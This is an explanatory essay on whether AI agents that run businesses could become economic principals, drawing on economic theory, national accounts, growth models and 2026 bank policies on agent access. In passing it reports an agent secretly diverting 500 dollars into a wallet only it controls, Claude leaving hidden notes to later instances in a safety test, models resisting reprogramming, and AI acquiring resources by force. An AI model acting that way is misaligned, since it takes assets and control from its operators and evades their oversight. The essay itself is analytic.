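# When AI Agents Act as Economic Principals Instead of Capital

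## What separates capital, labour and an economic principal

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Some AI agents now buy goods, agree terms with suppliers and manage small businesses, so their place in economics is less obvious than it was. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have largely treated AI as a tool that firms add to production. On that view, AI is either capital, which a person or firm owns and uses, or a substitute for human labour. But an AI system could instead act as an economic principal, a party that holds assets, decides how to use them and keeps what is left after costs.

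An operator, the person or firm that deploys an AI agent and on whose behalf it acts, might put 10,000 dollars in a bank account, give the agent access and tell it to run a small shop selling kitchen goods. Companies have run real shops much like this. The agent picks the suppliers, sets the prices and negotiates with the landlord. Over a year, the shop takes in 40,000 dollars and spends 34,000 on stock, rent and computing, leaving a profit of 6,000. Then a kettle the shop sold starts a fire in a customer's kitchen.

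The agent ran the whole business and chose to stock the kettles, but the operator owns the unsold ones and receives the 6,000 dollars. The customer will sue the operator over the kitchen, and probably the kettle's manufacturer too.

### Capital and labour are both inputs

The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) is the current international standard governments use to measure their economies. In a draft chapter on digitalisation, the United Nations classifies AI systems as a special type of software and counts them as fixed assets, which are produced things that firms use in production for more than a year. A robot with AI built into it still counts as equipment. The United Nations suggests that statisticians assume a long working life for an AI program because, unlike a machine that wears out, it may get better with use.

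Labour is the work people do in production, usually for pay. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI is both capital and "synthetic labor", because firms can own and accumulate it, and it does thinking work they used to pay people to do. Both descriptions fit the shop's agent, which is software and does a shop manager's job.

This agent differs from a human manager, though, in a way that neither label describes. A human manager owns her wage, and after some years of saving she can open her own shop. The agent's nearest equivalent to a wage is the computing bill, and that money goes to the company that supplies the model. The agent owns none of the proceeds of its work, however much it does.

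So whether AI is more like a machine or a worker doesn't settle whether it could be a principal, because machines and workers are both inputs for which the shop pays an agreed price. A principal differs from both in its position after the shop has paid every agreed price and followed every agreed instruction.

### What is left over, and who decides the rest

Part of what remains is money, the difference between what a business takes in and what it has promised to pay out. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, point out that most parties have contracts for fixed sums, or for sums tied to some measure of performance. The party that has to absorb the difference is the residual claimant. In the shop it is the operator, who gets the 6,000 dollars in a good year. If the shop had taken in only 30,000, the missing 4,000 would have come out of the operator's original 10,000.

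The other part is decisions. No contract covers everything that might happen, and Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of ownership on that fact. In their simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't cover, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as having this residual right of control, which is the right to decide everything about the asset that the owner has not already given away by contract.

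Residual control is worth money even to someone with no formal share in the profits. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, imagines a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant has a long-term contract for coal, but ten years in, ash content turns out to matter, and the contract doesn't cover it. The mine's owner can go on supplying ashy coal and charge a high price for anything cleaner, since the plant has no other mine nearby. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, she could order the manager to dig the cleaner coal.

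The operator's instructions to the shop agent have similar gaps. They may not cover, for example, a café's offer to buy the entire stock at a discount. The agent may accept within seconds, and the operator may hear of it a week later. The agent could make that decision only because the operator had delegated the authority to it, and the operator can revoke that authority.

Operators usually rent AI models instead of owning them, so any right over the model that the rental terms don't grant stays with the developer, including the right to change or retire it. The operator therefore has residual control of the shop but not of the model that manages it. How much this matters depends on how easily the operator could switch models. Hart similarly argues that buying the coal mine gains the power plant little if the mine's manager is indispensable, because she can demand a huge raise before doing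 as she is told. If only one model could run the shop, its developer could make similar demands of the operator.

### Three meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists, lawyers and economists use the word "agent" to mean different things. In computer science, an agent is a kind of software, as described above.

In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another, the principal, and to bind them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one with a duty of loyalty. It arises when two persons agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A program is not a person in law and cannot give that agreement, so the shop's AI agent is not the operator's legal agent, even when it orders kettles in the operator's name.

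Economists focus more on what delegation costs than on loyalty and authority. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service and delegate some decision-making to them. Because the two sides want different things, the principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent may spend money on guarantees of good conduct (bonding). Agency costs are the sum of these two expenses and the loss from bad decisions that remains despite them.

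Jensen and Meckling wrote about people, but much of their analysis also applies to software. An operator who reads the purchase log every evening is monitoring. The money spent on kettles that no customer wanted is the remaining loss. Bonding applies poorly, since an agent with no assets has nothing to pledge. Hadfield and Koh also see a version of Grossman and Hart's problem in how developers build AI systems. In their view, a developer cannot specify the right behaviour for every situation, just as two firms cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what goal the finished system is pursuing.

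In agency law and in Jensen and Meckling's theory, the principal is whoever the agent works for. An economic principal is a party with a stake of its own, whether or not anyone works for it. The shop's operator is a principal in both senses.

### The corporation as precedent

An economic principal doesn't have to be human. A legal person is any human or entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Corporations have had that status for centuries. If the operator sets up a company and moves the shop into it, the company owns the kettles, rents the premises and faces the customer in court.

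Humans still make all the decisions, however. Jensen and Meckling call the firm a legal fiction and warn against crediting it with motives. Grossman and Hart say that shareholders collectively control a corporation and delegate that control to the board of directors. Fama and Jensen break a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the results. In a large corporation, managers propose decisions and carry them out, the board approves them and checks the results, and the shareholders, who mostly do none of these things, bear the risk.

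The split addresses a worry that Jensen and Meckling quote from Adam Smith at the start of their paper, that company directors, as managers of "other people's money", will not watch over it as partners watch over their own. Fama and Jensen argue that such companies survive anyway because the people who propose and carry out decisions are not the people who approve and check them. Where a few people do all four, as in a family firm, they usually hold most of the claims on the profit, so they are careful because their own money is at stake.

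### Four tests and five cases

The closest official equivalent to an economic principal is what statisticians call an institutional unit. In the United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, another draft chapter of the national accounts standard, such a unit can own assets in its own right, make economic decisions for which it is legally responsible, take on debts and enter into contracts. It also has a full set of accounts, or could sensibly have one. Only households and legal or social entities (companies, non-profits, governments) qualify. The definition cannot require a right to distribute profit, because it includes non-profits, whose rules bar whoever controls them from taking the surplus.

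Adding Fama and Jensen's residual claim to that definition, and dropping the accounts, gives four tests of whether something is an economic principal:

- Holding assets: does it have title to them, or at least the power to keep others away from them?
- Deciding on their use: does its choice stand when the instructions run out, or when someone else objects?
- Keeping the surplus: does it receive what is left after costs, to spend or reinvest as it chooses?
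- Answering for losses: can a court hold it liable, and does it have anything for the court to take?

The last test has two parts because holding a party liable achieves little if it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Hadfield and Koh consider letting people sue AI agents directly, but add that the agents would need their own assets for a court to seize.

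The table applies the tests to five versions of the shop.

| Version of the shop | Who holds the assets | Who decides | Who keeps the surplus | Who answers for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program forecasts demand and a shopkeeper places the orders | Shopkeeper | Shopkeeper | Shopkeeper | Shopkeeper |
| An AI agent spends its operator's money | Operator | Agent day to day, operator in the last resort | Operator | Operator |
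| An AI agent manages a company with a human owner | Company | Agent, unless the owner overrules it | Owner, through the company | Company, up to its assets |
| An AI agent manages an entity with no human owner | Entity | Agent | Entity | Entity, up to its assets |
| An AI agent holds resources that nobody gave it | Operator in law, agent in fact | Agent | Agent, in fact | Not the agent; perhaps the operator or developer |

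The forecasting program is only capital. The agent with its operator's money passes part of one test because it proposes and carries out decisions, while the operator keeps the right to approve and check them. An operator who never looks at the log still has that right, but in practice the agent makes every decision.

A Delaware draft bill of June 2026 would recognise a company with a human owner and an AI manager as an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC spreads the four powers over three parties, as large corporations do. But in Fama and Jensen's terms, if the agent proposes, approves and carries out its own decisions, the company loses the separation of these roles that protects shareholders elsewhere. It also lacks the family firm's safeguard, because the manager has no money at stake. Under their theory, the remedy is for the owner to approve and check decisions in person,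 which requires some of the labour the AI was supposed to save.

The owner's hold on the surplus is also a little less firm than it appears in the table. One of the investor fears Hart lists is that a human manager will reinvest the profits instead of paying them out. A shop agent that spends each year's 6,000 dollars on more stock and computing does the same. The owner still has a claim to the surplus but has received none of it, and the value of that claim depends on the owner's readiness to step in.

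Without a human owner, nobody can step in on those grounds. The nearest existing model is the non-profit, whose surplus stays inside the organisation, but a non-profit has human trustees, and here an AI agent does their work. This version comes closest to making an AI system a principal, though the title, surplus and liability still belong to the entity, not the software. Much then depends on who can replace the agent under the founding documents. A person or court with that power has residual control, and if nobody has it, the agent has residual control in practice.

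In the last version, the shop's agent moves 500 dollars of the takings into a wallet without the operator's agreement. A wallet is software that holds the cryptographic keys controlling digital money. Only the agent has these keys, so only it can spend the money, though the operator still has the legal claim to it.

In ordinary business, one party can also hold title to an asset while another has economic control of it. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) distinguishes the legal owner of an asset from its economic owner, who is entitled to the benefits of using it in return for accepting the risks. If the shop has a delivery van on a long finance lease, the leasing company is the legal owner and the shop, which takes the gains and losses from using the van, is the economic owner. The two sides agreed to that split, and the shop took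 on the risk. But the agent with the wallet has no agreement with anyone and bears no risk that a court could enforce, so it is not an economic owner in the statisticians' sense either.

Grossman and Hart's definition gives a less certain answer. They treat ownership and control as the same thing and come close to defining ownership as the power to exercise control, which the agent plainly has over the 500 dollars. Elsewhere they write of the *right* to control, which the agent lacks. The difference hardly matters for a printing press, because a court can send someone to enforce the right. They also quote the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, "The owner is allowed to exclude all", and whether the agent fits that description depends on the word "allowed". The agent can exclude everyone from the wallet, including the operator, without anyone's permission, and a court that rules for the operator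 still needs the keys to enforce its ruling.

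## How economic models treat AI that owns things

Most models of a whole economy assume that every asset has a human owner, so they cannot represent the 500 dollars in the shop agent's wallet. Economists rarely argue for this assumption. It comes from the way they divide up national income, which starts with a formula called the production function.

### Three ways to add AI to the production function

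A production function gives the amount an economy can make from its inputs. The simplest version is Y = F(K, L), where output (Y) depends on capital (K), such as machines, buildings and software, and on labour (L). Economists usually assume competitive markets, in which each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. The formula then also gives the wage and the shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital.

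Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital (K) and 100 workers (L), and its output is √(K × L), which is 100. Under this formula, capital and labour each earn half of output, so the wage is 0.50. Investors then add 300 units of AI.

If AI is ordinary capital, K rises to 400 and output to 200. Each worker now has four times as much equipment, and the wage doubles to 1.00.

If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, the 300 units count as 300 extra workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes this assumption for only one of its three types of labour. The other two are people who work alongside AI and people who build it. If AI can replace everyone, output is again 200, but 400 workers, human and artificial, share the original 100 units of capital, so the wage falls to 0.25.

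The third approach divides production into tasks, some for machines and some for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, conclude that automation always reduces labour's share of income, and may reduce the demand for labour even while it raises productivity. New tasks that people do better than machines have the opposite effect. Suppose machines did half of all tasks before AI arrived and do three quarters afterwards. Output rises to 248 and the wage to 0.62, which is better than the original 0.50 but well below the 1.00 that workers would earn if AI had only given them more equipment. (The formula here is Y = ½ × (K/β)^β × (L/(1−β))^(1−β), where β is the machines' share of tasks. When β is one half, it reduces to the square root above.)

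| How AI enters the model | Output | Wage | Workers' share | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| As capital | 200 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| As a perfect substitute for labour | 200 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| As a performer of tasks | 248 | 0.62 | 25% | 75% |

Wages fall in the third row only because ordinary capital stays at 100. If it also quadrupled, the wage would return to 0.50, but the workers' share would stay at 12.5%. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can. The paper finds that wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex to automate.

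*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. A worker then earns at most the cost of running the computers that could replace her. Restrepo expects that amount to be higher, on average, than what people earned before AGI. But because computing power keeps growing and the human contribution doesn't, labour's share of income tends to zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the long-run limit for computing at about 10^54. Even at the top of the range for brains, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

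### Every owner is a household

The owners in the last column of the table are people, and in all three versions everything AI earns goes to human households as profit, interest or a higher share price. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, models an economy that becomes fully automated and whose output grows beyond any limit in a finite time, yet a standard household still decides how much of that output to consume and how much to save. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) makes the same assumption when it defines success as a fully automated economy that provides what people want, as indicated by their purchases.

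In the perfect-substitute case, the AI systems earn 75 of the 200. If they keep that money and spend it on computing for their own purposes, national output is still 200, but households have only 125 to spend or save. Output per person then overstates average human income by 60%. When companies retain profits, their shares become more valuable, and households own those shares directly or through funds, but nobody owns shares in an AI system that keeps its own earnings.

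Purchases also stop being a reliable guide to what people want. If 75 of the 200 is AI spending, an economy that responds perfectly to demand will use a large share of its resources to produce what AIs buy.

The first welfare theorem, economists' main argument that markets serve people well, has a similar gap. It states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier (2026) points out in *Post-AGI Economies* that the theorem assumes a fixed list of who counts as "anyone". The list usually includes only humans and treats everything else as an instrument.

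Perrier restates the theorem by giving each AI system a status that determines whether it counts when judging efficiency. A tool doesn't count because it has no welfare and makes no choices of its own, and a delegate doesn't count because it chooses on behalf of someone else. An "agent", in Perrier's sense, counts because it functions as a self-directed decision-maker, and a "welfare subject" counts because it may be sentient or conscious. Someone has to settle these statuses before trading starts, and whether the market outcome is efficient depends on them. If the AI systems in the example don't count, the outcome is inefficient, because moving their 75 to households would help people and harm no one who counts. The same outcome, with identical prices and quantities, may be efficient if the AI systems do count.

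An AI system that owns money but has no welfare fits poorly into Perrier's model. It makes choices, so it isn't a tool. It also isn't a delegate, because every delegate in the model has a principal whose welfare counts.

### Korinek's economy of humans and machines

The economist Anton Korinek dropped the household assumption in a series of talks some years before AI agents could run a shop. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) imagines a visitor from another galaxy who watches people and machines interact and cannot tell which are in charge. In conventional economics, humans consume, work and have preferences, while machines absorb investment, supply capital services and follow the available technology. Korinek instead describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply services in return, so food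 for a worker and electricity for a server both count as "absorption".

Korinek reworks the American national accounts on this basis. In mid-2018, at annual rates, human absorption (consumption) was 13.9 trillion dollars, or 68% of GDP, and machine absorption (investment) was 3.6 trillion, or 18%. Government spending, which humans and machines share, was 3.5 trillion, or 17%. The three add up to more than 100% because the United States imported more than it exported. He considers the machine figure far too low, because most of what firms' computer systems use is recorded as a running cost rather than as investment. The figure is also too high in one respect, because investment includes new houses, which people live in.

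Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, sets out the mathematics. Humans and machines produce a single good with the help of something in fixed supply, such as land or energy:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is the amount of land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. The exponent α is land's share of income. Each kind of entity has a subsistence level, and its population grows when its members absorb more than that and shrinks when they absorb less. Thomas Malthus described human populations this way in 1798.

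As a numerical example, suppose α is one half and there are 100 units of land. A person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. A machine does four units of work and needs the same one unit of output.

Without machines, the land supports 100 people. With the number of machines that is best for people, it supports 133 people and 67 machines, and output is 200. Korinek calls this point the human maximum. Machines help people here because they produce well over their upkeep. In this example, people would do better without machines if each machine did less than two units of work per unit of upkeep. The land could also support 400 machines and no people, and output would then be 400, twice the output at the human maximum. Korinek uses such machine-only economies to reject the idea that production needs humans to provide demand, since machines that buy their own energy and parts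 can provide enough.

At the human maximum, a person's work earns 0.25, a quarter of what she needs to live, and her share of the land rent provides the other 0.75. The machines earn exactly their upkeep. Korinek says this arrangement can mean either that humans own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". The two readings differ legally, but every quantity in the model is the same under both. In this model, people would therefore lose nothing if the machines were freed, though they would lose the rent if they no longer owned the land.

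*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) describes several ways machines could acquire land. Within the system of property rights, someone might give it to them, or they might save up for it because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside that system, they might take it by outwitting people or using force. Korinek cites the computer virus as an existing example of absorbing resources outside the market.

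His most general result concerns a future in which machines keep getting more productive. Human wages and human numbers then go to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People stay at the human maximum, which means machines have no property rights of their own.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
- Human labour remains essential for something that machines cannot do without.

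The third condition fails if, as Restrepo assumes, computers can do all the work. The second looks doubtful too, because data centres and homes use the same electricity. That leaves mostly the first condition to rely on, which depends on law and enforcement.

These are conference slides, and the model is deliberately simple. Human populations in rich countries do not grow whenever incomes rise, and Korinek applies the subsistence version mainly to poorer countries. But the conclusion about land doesn't depend on how population responds to income, because people who cannot afford to live will die out whatever their birth rate. A more serious gap is that the model assumes machines spend what they get on maintaining and multiplying themselves. Korinek supports this with an argument from AI safety research that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a sufficiently intelligent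 system will try to gather them. Experiments are needed to test whether real AI agents do this.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a more recent model of the two populations and adds a risk particular to software. Copies of an AI system have the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and often run in the same data centres, so one failure can affect them all at once. The model uses a result from evolutionary theory to work out which behaviour natural selection would favour under this shared risk.

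### Whether AI agents choose as the models assume

In Korinek's framework, an entity's behaviour can be written as if it were maximising something, provided the behaviour is fairly consistent. Hadfield and Koh say it's too early to assume that AI agents meet this requirement.

There are good reasons to apply the standard models to AI agents. Developers build AI systems that pursue an objective with the actions and information available to them, as consumers do in economics textbooks. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments from 2025 in which language models made choices consistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, in which a chooser weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They also note that the language models' training data included economics textbooks, so some resemblance to the theory is expected.

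Hadfield and Koh cite other research that disputes whether language models have stable preferences. An earlier draft of theirs also reported that the best model of 2024 scored only 33% above guessing on tests of strategic economic reasoning. That result is now out of date. The tests also measured how well a model solves economics problems, and a model could solve them all even if its preferences changed from day to day.

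Training fits the standard picture worst. Economists take a consumer's preferences as given, but an AI agent's preferences are part of a product, and its developer shapes them through incomplete rewards, further adjustments and hidden instructions. This can have strange side effects. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers had trained only to put security flaws into code. It also began suggesting that users with marriage trouble hire an assassin, which the original model had not done.

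An agent's preferences may also change while it is at work. Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent might deliberately change its future preferences if that would better serve its present ones. People may also try to reprogram it, and some models have resisted. In one safety test, Anthropic's Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

When an agent shops on someone's behalf, such departures amount to buying mistakes. Hadfield and Koh argue that these mistakes need not distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so regulators can't assume that the mistakes will cancel out across the market. An agent with its own money would raise a different problem. Models of saving assume that whoever saves this year will want roughly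 the same things next year, but an AI system's aims may change with each update. Economists could therefore infer little about how the system would use its savings from the amount it had saved.

### New factors and new names

Several recent papers propose a separate category for AI in economic models. These papers are most useful where the new category yields a prediction that the old ones did not.

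Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, handle this best. They write output as Y = F(K, L, Λ), where Λ is "artificial labour", which does the work of labour but can be owned and accumulated like capital. They then ask when automation can pay for itself. At first it needs workers' savings as well as owners', but it also reduces the wages that workers save from. "Breakaway" comes when the savings from capital and artificial labour alone cover the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further.

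In the perfect-substitute example, capital earns 100 and AI earns 75. If their owners save 40% of this combined income, they save 70. If maintenance and further automation cost 65, the owners' savings cover it, so the economy would keep automating even if workers saved nothing.

Some results are hard to guess from the older models. More automation can strengthen breakaway even when it lowers total output, because it shifts income towards the people whose savings finance it. Total wages can fall because there are fewer human jobs, even if average pay in the remaining ones holds steady or rises. A job stays human as long as one of its core tasks needs a person. If 90% of tasks were automated, and those tasks were spread at random across jobs, 41% of jobs with five core tasks would still need a person.

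Artificial labour in this model still has owners, who receive its income. But the condition for breakaway depends only on how much of that income is saved, regardless of who saves it. Human owners slow breakaway by spending some of the income on themselves. An AI system that kept its income of 75 and reinvested all of it would raise total savings from 70 to 115.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) includes a version of its model in which AI is an "independent productive entity" with its own share of a country's resources. The equation adds AI's output to human output to get a national total, but has no term for who receives the output. This version makes AI independent in production without changing ownership.

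In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) offer a function for "action capacity" that includes human judgement, AI models, robots, computing, energy and "auditable trust". They present statistics on investment, robots and electricity use to show that a new vocabulary is needed, but say they do not estimate causal effects. So far their framework is a set of labels, and Zeytoon-Nejad's description of AI as both capital and synthetic labour, though useful, has the same limitation.

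*Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) takes the opposite position, that AI cannot be an independent factor of production and raises output only through human cognitive capacity. It makes a forecast that ten years of data could refute, but an agent that picks suppliers and sets prices by itself for weeks is already hard to reconcile with the theory.

### The case for calling it capital anyway

A defender of the old models can grant that machines make decisions and still deny that this matters. Consider an investment fund in which a program chooses every trade. The program may handle billions of dollars, and no investor may understand its trades, but the fund's gains and losses still go to the investors. Economists would not count the program as part of the population or give it a line in the national accounts.

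On this view, an AI agent is the same thing with more to do. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as systems that act "on behalf of principals", so the definition itself includes an owner or client. In Perrier's accounting, a delegate's own entry is zero, and everything it spends goes into its principal's budget. Perrier also shows that if the delegate's objective and the principal's welfare are on the same scale, the principal's loss from a badly aligned delegate is at most twice the largest gap between the two. That makes misalignment an agency cost, which economists have studied for half a century and can describe without a new kind of economic actor.

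I find no answer to this argument in the models themselves.

 Whether it holds depends on facts about ownership and control, and the four tests from the previous section pick those out.

The fund is a good analogy for how the shop agent holds assets. A custodian keeps the fund's securities for the investors, and the shop agent spends money from a bank account that belongs to its operator. The analogy fails for the agent with the secret wallet, whose operator is more like an investor whose fund has stopped responding.

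Investors accept decisions made by a program they don't understand because they can sell their units or vote to replace the manager. An operator who can switch the agent off is in the same position. If the operator can't switch it off, or if the model is as indispensable as Hart's mine manager, ownership gives much less control than treating the agent as capital implies. Korinek sees an early version of this in large technology companies, which build up wealth while their shareholders have very limited control.

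The surplus test separates the cases most clearly. A fund can reinvest its gains for decades and they still belong to the investors, who can cash in their units. The gains of an AI-managed company with a human owner likewise belong to that owner, even if the company never pays a dividend. If an AI-managed entity has no owner, nobody has a claim on its gains. Economists could still call its computers capital, but no household would receive the income from them, and the arithmetic of the 200 and the 125 would apply.

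Investors in a fund and the owner of an AI-managed company lose at most what they put in. When an entity without an owner runs out of assets, the people it harmed bear the remaining loss.

Legal ownership may not be enough even where all four tests favour the humans. In their earlier draft, Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI is purely a factor of production, as the capital framing requires. Machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing more AI and human consumption falls to zero.

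## How AI agents hold and spend money

Of the four tests for an economic principal, holding assets is the easiest to check, because money can only be in a few places. Dollars in a bank account belong to the person or company named on the account. Anyone who has the keys to a digital wallet can move the tokens in it. An AI agent can spend from either, but it can hold money without an operator only in a wallet.

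Suppose the shop's agent is buying 20 kettles from an online wholesaler for 500 dollars. It could log in to the operator's bank account, use a card, or pay from a wallet. These methods differ in who can stop the payment and who can get the money back.

### A name or a key

A US bank has to identify its customers when they open accounts. It asks a person for a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and asks a company which human controls it. These "know your customer" checks are meant to confirm that a human or a company is who they claim to be. *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks now need a "know your agent" framework too.

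The shop's agent would fail the existing checks. It has no date of birth or tax number, and it cannot sign the account contract because it isn't a legal person. A company with an AI manager could have an account in its own name, but the bank would still ask for a responsible human.

A program can create a wallet without passing any checks. It picks a very large random number, called the private key, and calculates an address from it. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. These computers accept a transfer from the address if it carries a valid signature made with the key, whether a person or a program signed it.

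If the operator closes the business and disappears, the bank account is still in the operator's name, and the bank will eventually block it or pass the money to the operator's heirs or the state. By contrast, a wallet whose key only the agent has keeps working as long as the agent runs.

This independence has practical limits. The agent can buy kettles with tokens only if the wholesaler accepts tokens, and an exchange that turns tokens into dollars usually checks the customer's identity, much as a bank does. Most wallet payments by agents also use a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a fixed value against a currency, and the company that issues the stablecoin can freeze tokens.

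### Borrowing the operator's login

The crudest way to give an agent access to a bank account is to hand over a username and password. The agent then uses the bank's website as the operator would. Some customers evidently did this before their banks had a policy on it. *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions* (Chastain, 2026) relays an October 2026 Axios report that large US banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. "Unauthorised" here means that the bank had not approved the agents, though the customers may well have. Banking Dive points out that an agent using a customer's credentials is hard to tell apart from the customer.

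JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab announced within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, an AI product from Meta, dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised connectors read balances, so a shop's agent can see that the shop has enough money to buy kettles but cannot pay for them.

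*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports the banks' reasons. Citi says its ban is meant to protect accounts and information. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and it is keeping its restriction until it has worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. It is also working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

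US lenders have also told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. This worries banks because they would lose deposits that cost them almost nothing. For example, if a customer has 10,000 dollars in an account that pays no interest, an agent could keep the money in an account paying 4% and bring it back only when a bill is due. The customer would gain up to 400 dollars a year.

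Banks' restrictions on outside agents protect the banks as well as their customers, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell the two motives apart. Some banks clearly don't object to software managing cash in itself. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to sweep money between accounts, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, likewise observes that several of the largest US banks tightened their terms for outside agents while building their own assistants.

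### Terms for the agents that get in

A bank cannot recognise every agent, so it also needs a rule for those it fails to block. Citi (2026) added one to its online user agreement in November. Citi cautions customers against giving a third-party AI agent access to their accounts. If a customer does so anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, even when it conflicts with the customer's instructions to the agent.

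If the agent leaks the login details and someone else uses them, Citi counts that person's actions as authorised too. The customer has to monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether an instruction was valid. Citi can also cut off any agent without notice.

Much of this follows from older parts of the same agreement. Citi already forbade customers to share their passwords and treated instructions sent with a customer's credentials as if the customer had signed them. The new section applies that approach to software and specifies who bears the loss when the software errs or leaks. It also exempts AI tools that Citi provides, so who bears the loss from a mistaken transfer could depend on whether Citi provided the agent that made it.

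PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning, according to the news site TechCrunch, cited in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). The paper adds that the banks say they won't reverse transactions that automated assistants start, even mistaken ones.

Wells Fargo's version took effect on 24 November. In its customer summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank says only that it "may" treat requests from an AI tool as coming directly from the customer. The full text of the new section, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is stricter and states that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Wells Fargo does not screen what agents do, even when an attacker has manipulated them.

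Faisal reports that to switch an agent off, customers must also revoke its access, keep proof that they did and tell the bank, and that they remain responsible until the bank knows. An operator who deletes the shop agent's app but forgets to notify Wells Fargo could still be liable for the agent's next order. The bank may also require customers to register their agents, which would give it a rough form of "know your agent" checks.

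These terms operate within federal law, and the law is unclear about agents. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* sets out the limits. Suppose a thief steals a customer's password and takes 2,000 dollars:

- If she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most 50 dollars.
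- If she waits longer, but no more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first theft, she loses at most 500.
- If she waits longer still, she has no limit on transfers made after those 60 days and before she tells the bank.

Whether these limits cover an agent's transfers depends on who authorised them. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, argues that the protection may not apply when agents are involved, because of how the law treats customers who give someone else their payment credentials. A bank could also argue that an agent is not a "person", so its mistakes are the customer's own, like a mistyped amount.

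The bank's case is weaker if the agent is hacked. The customer gave her login only to the agent, so she can argue that nobody authorized the hacker. If a court agreed, Citi's clause on leaked credentials would not bind her, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

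Regulators have so far left the matter mostly to the banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general pressed Congress to do the opposite. In December, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that regulators had begun examining whether the banks' liability terms are unfair.

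None of this would help the shop, because Regulation E protects only consumers and the shop has a business account. Citi's business customers already accept responsibility when employees or third parties misuse their credentials.

### Accounts made for agents

Other financial companies give the agent its own account or compartment, so it never receives the operator's main login. Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, introduced Account for Agent in September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that an AI agent can hold. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business sets permissions and can step in.

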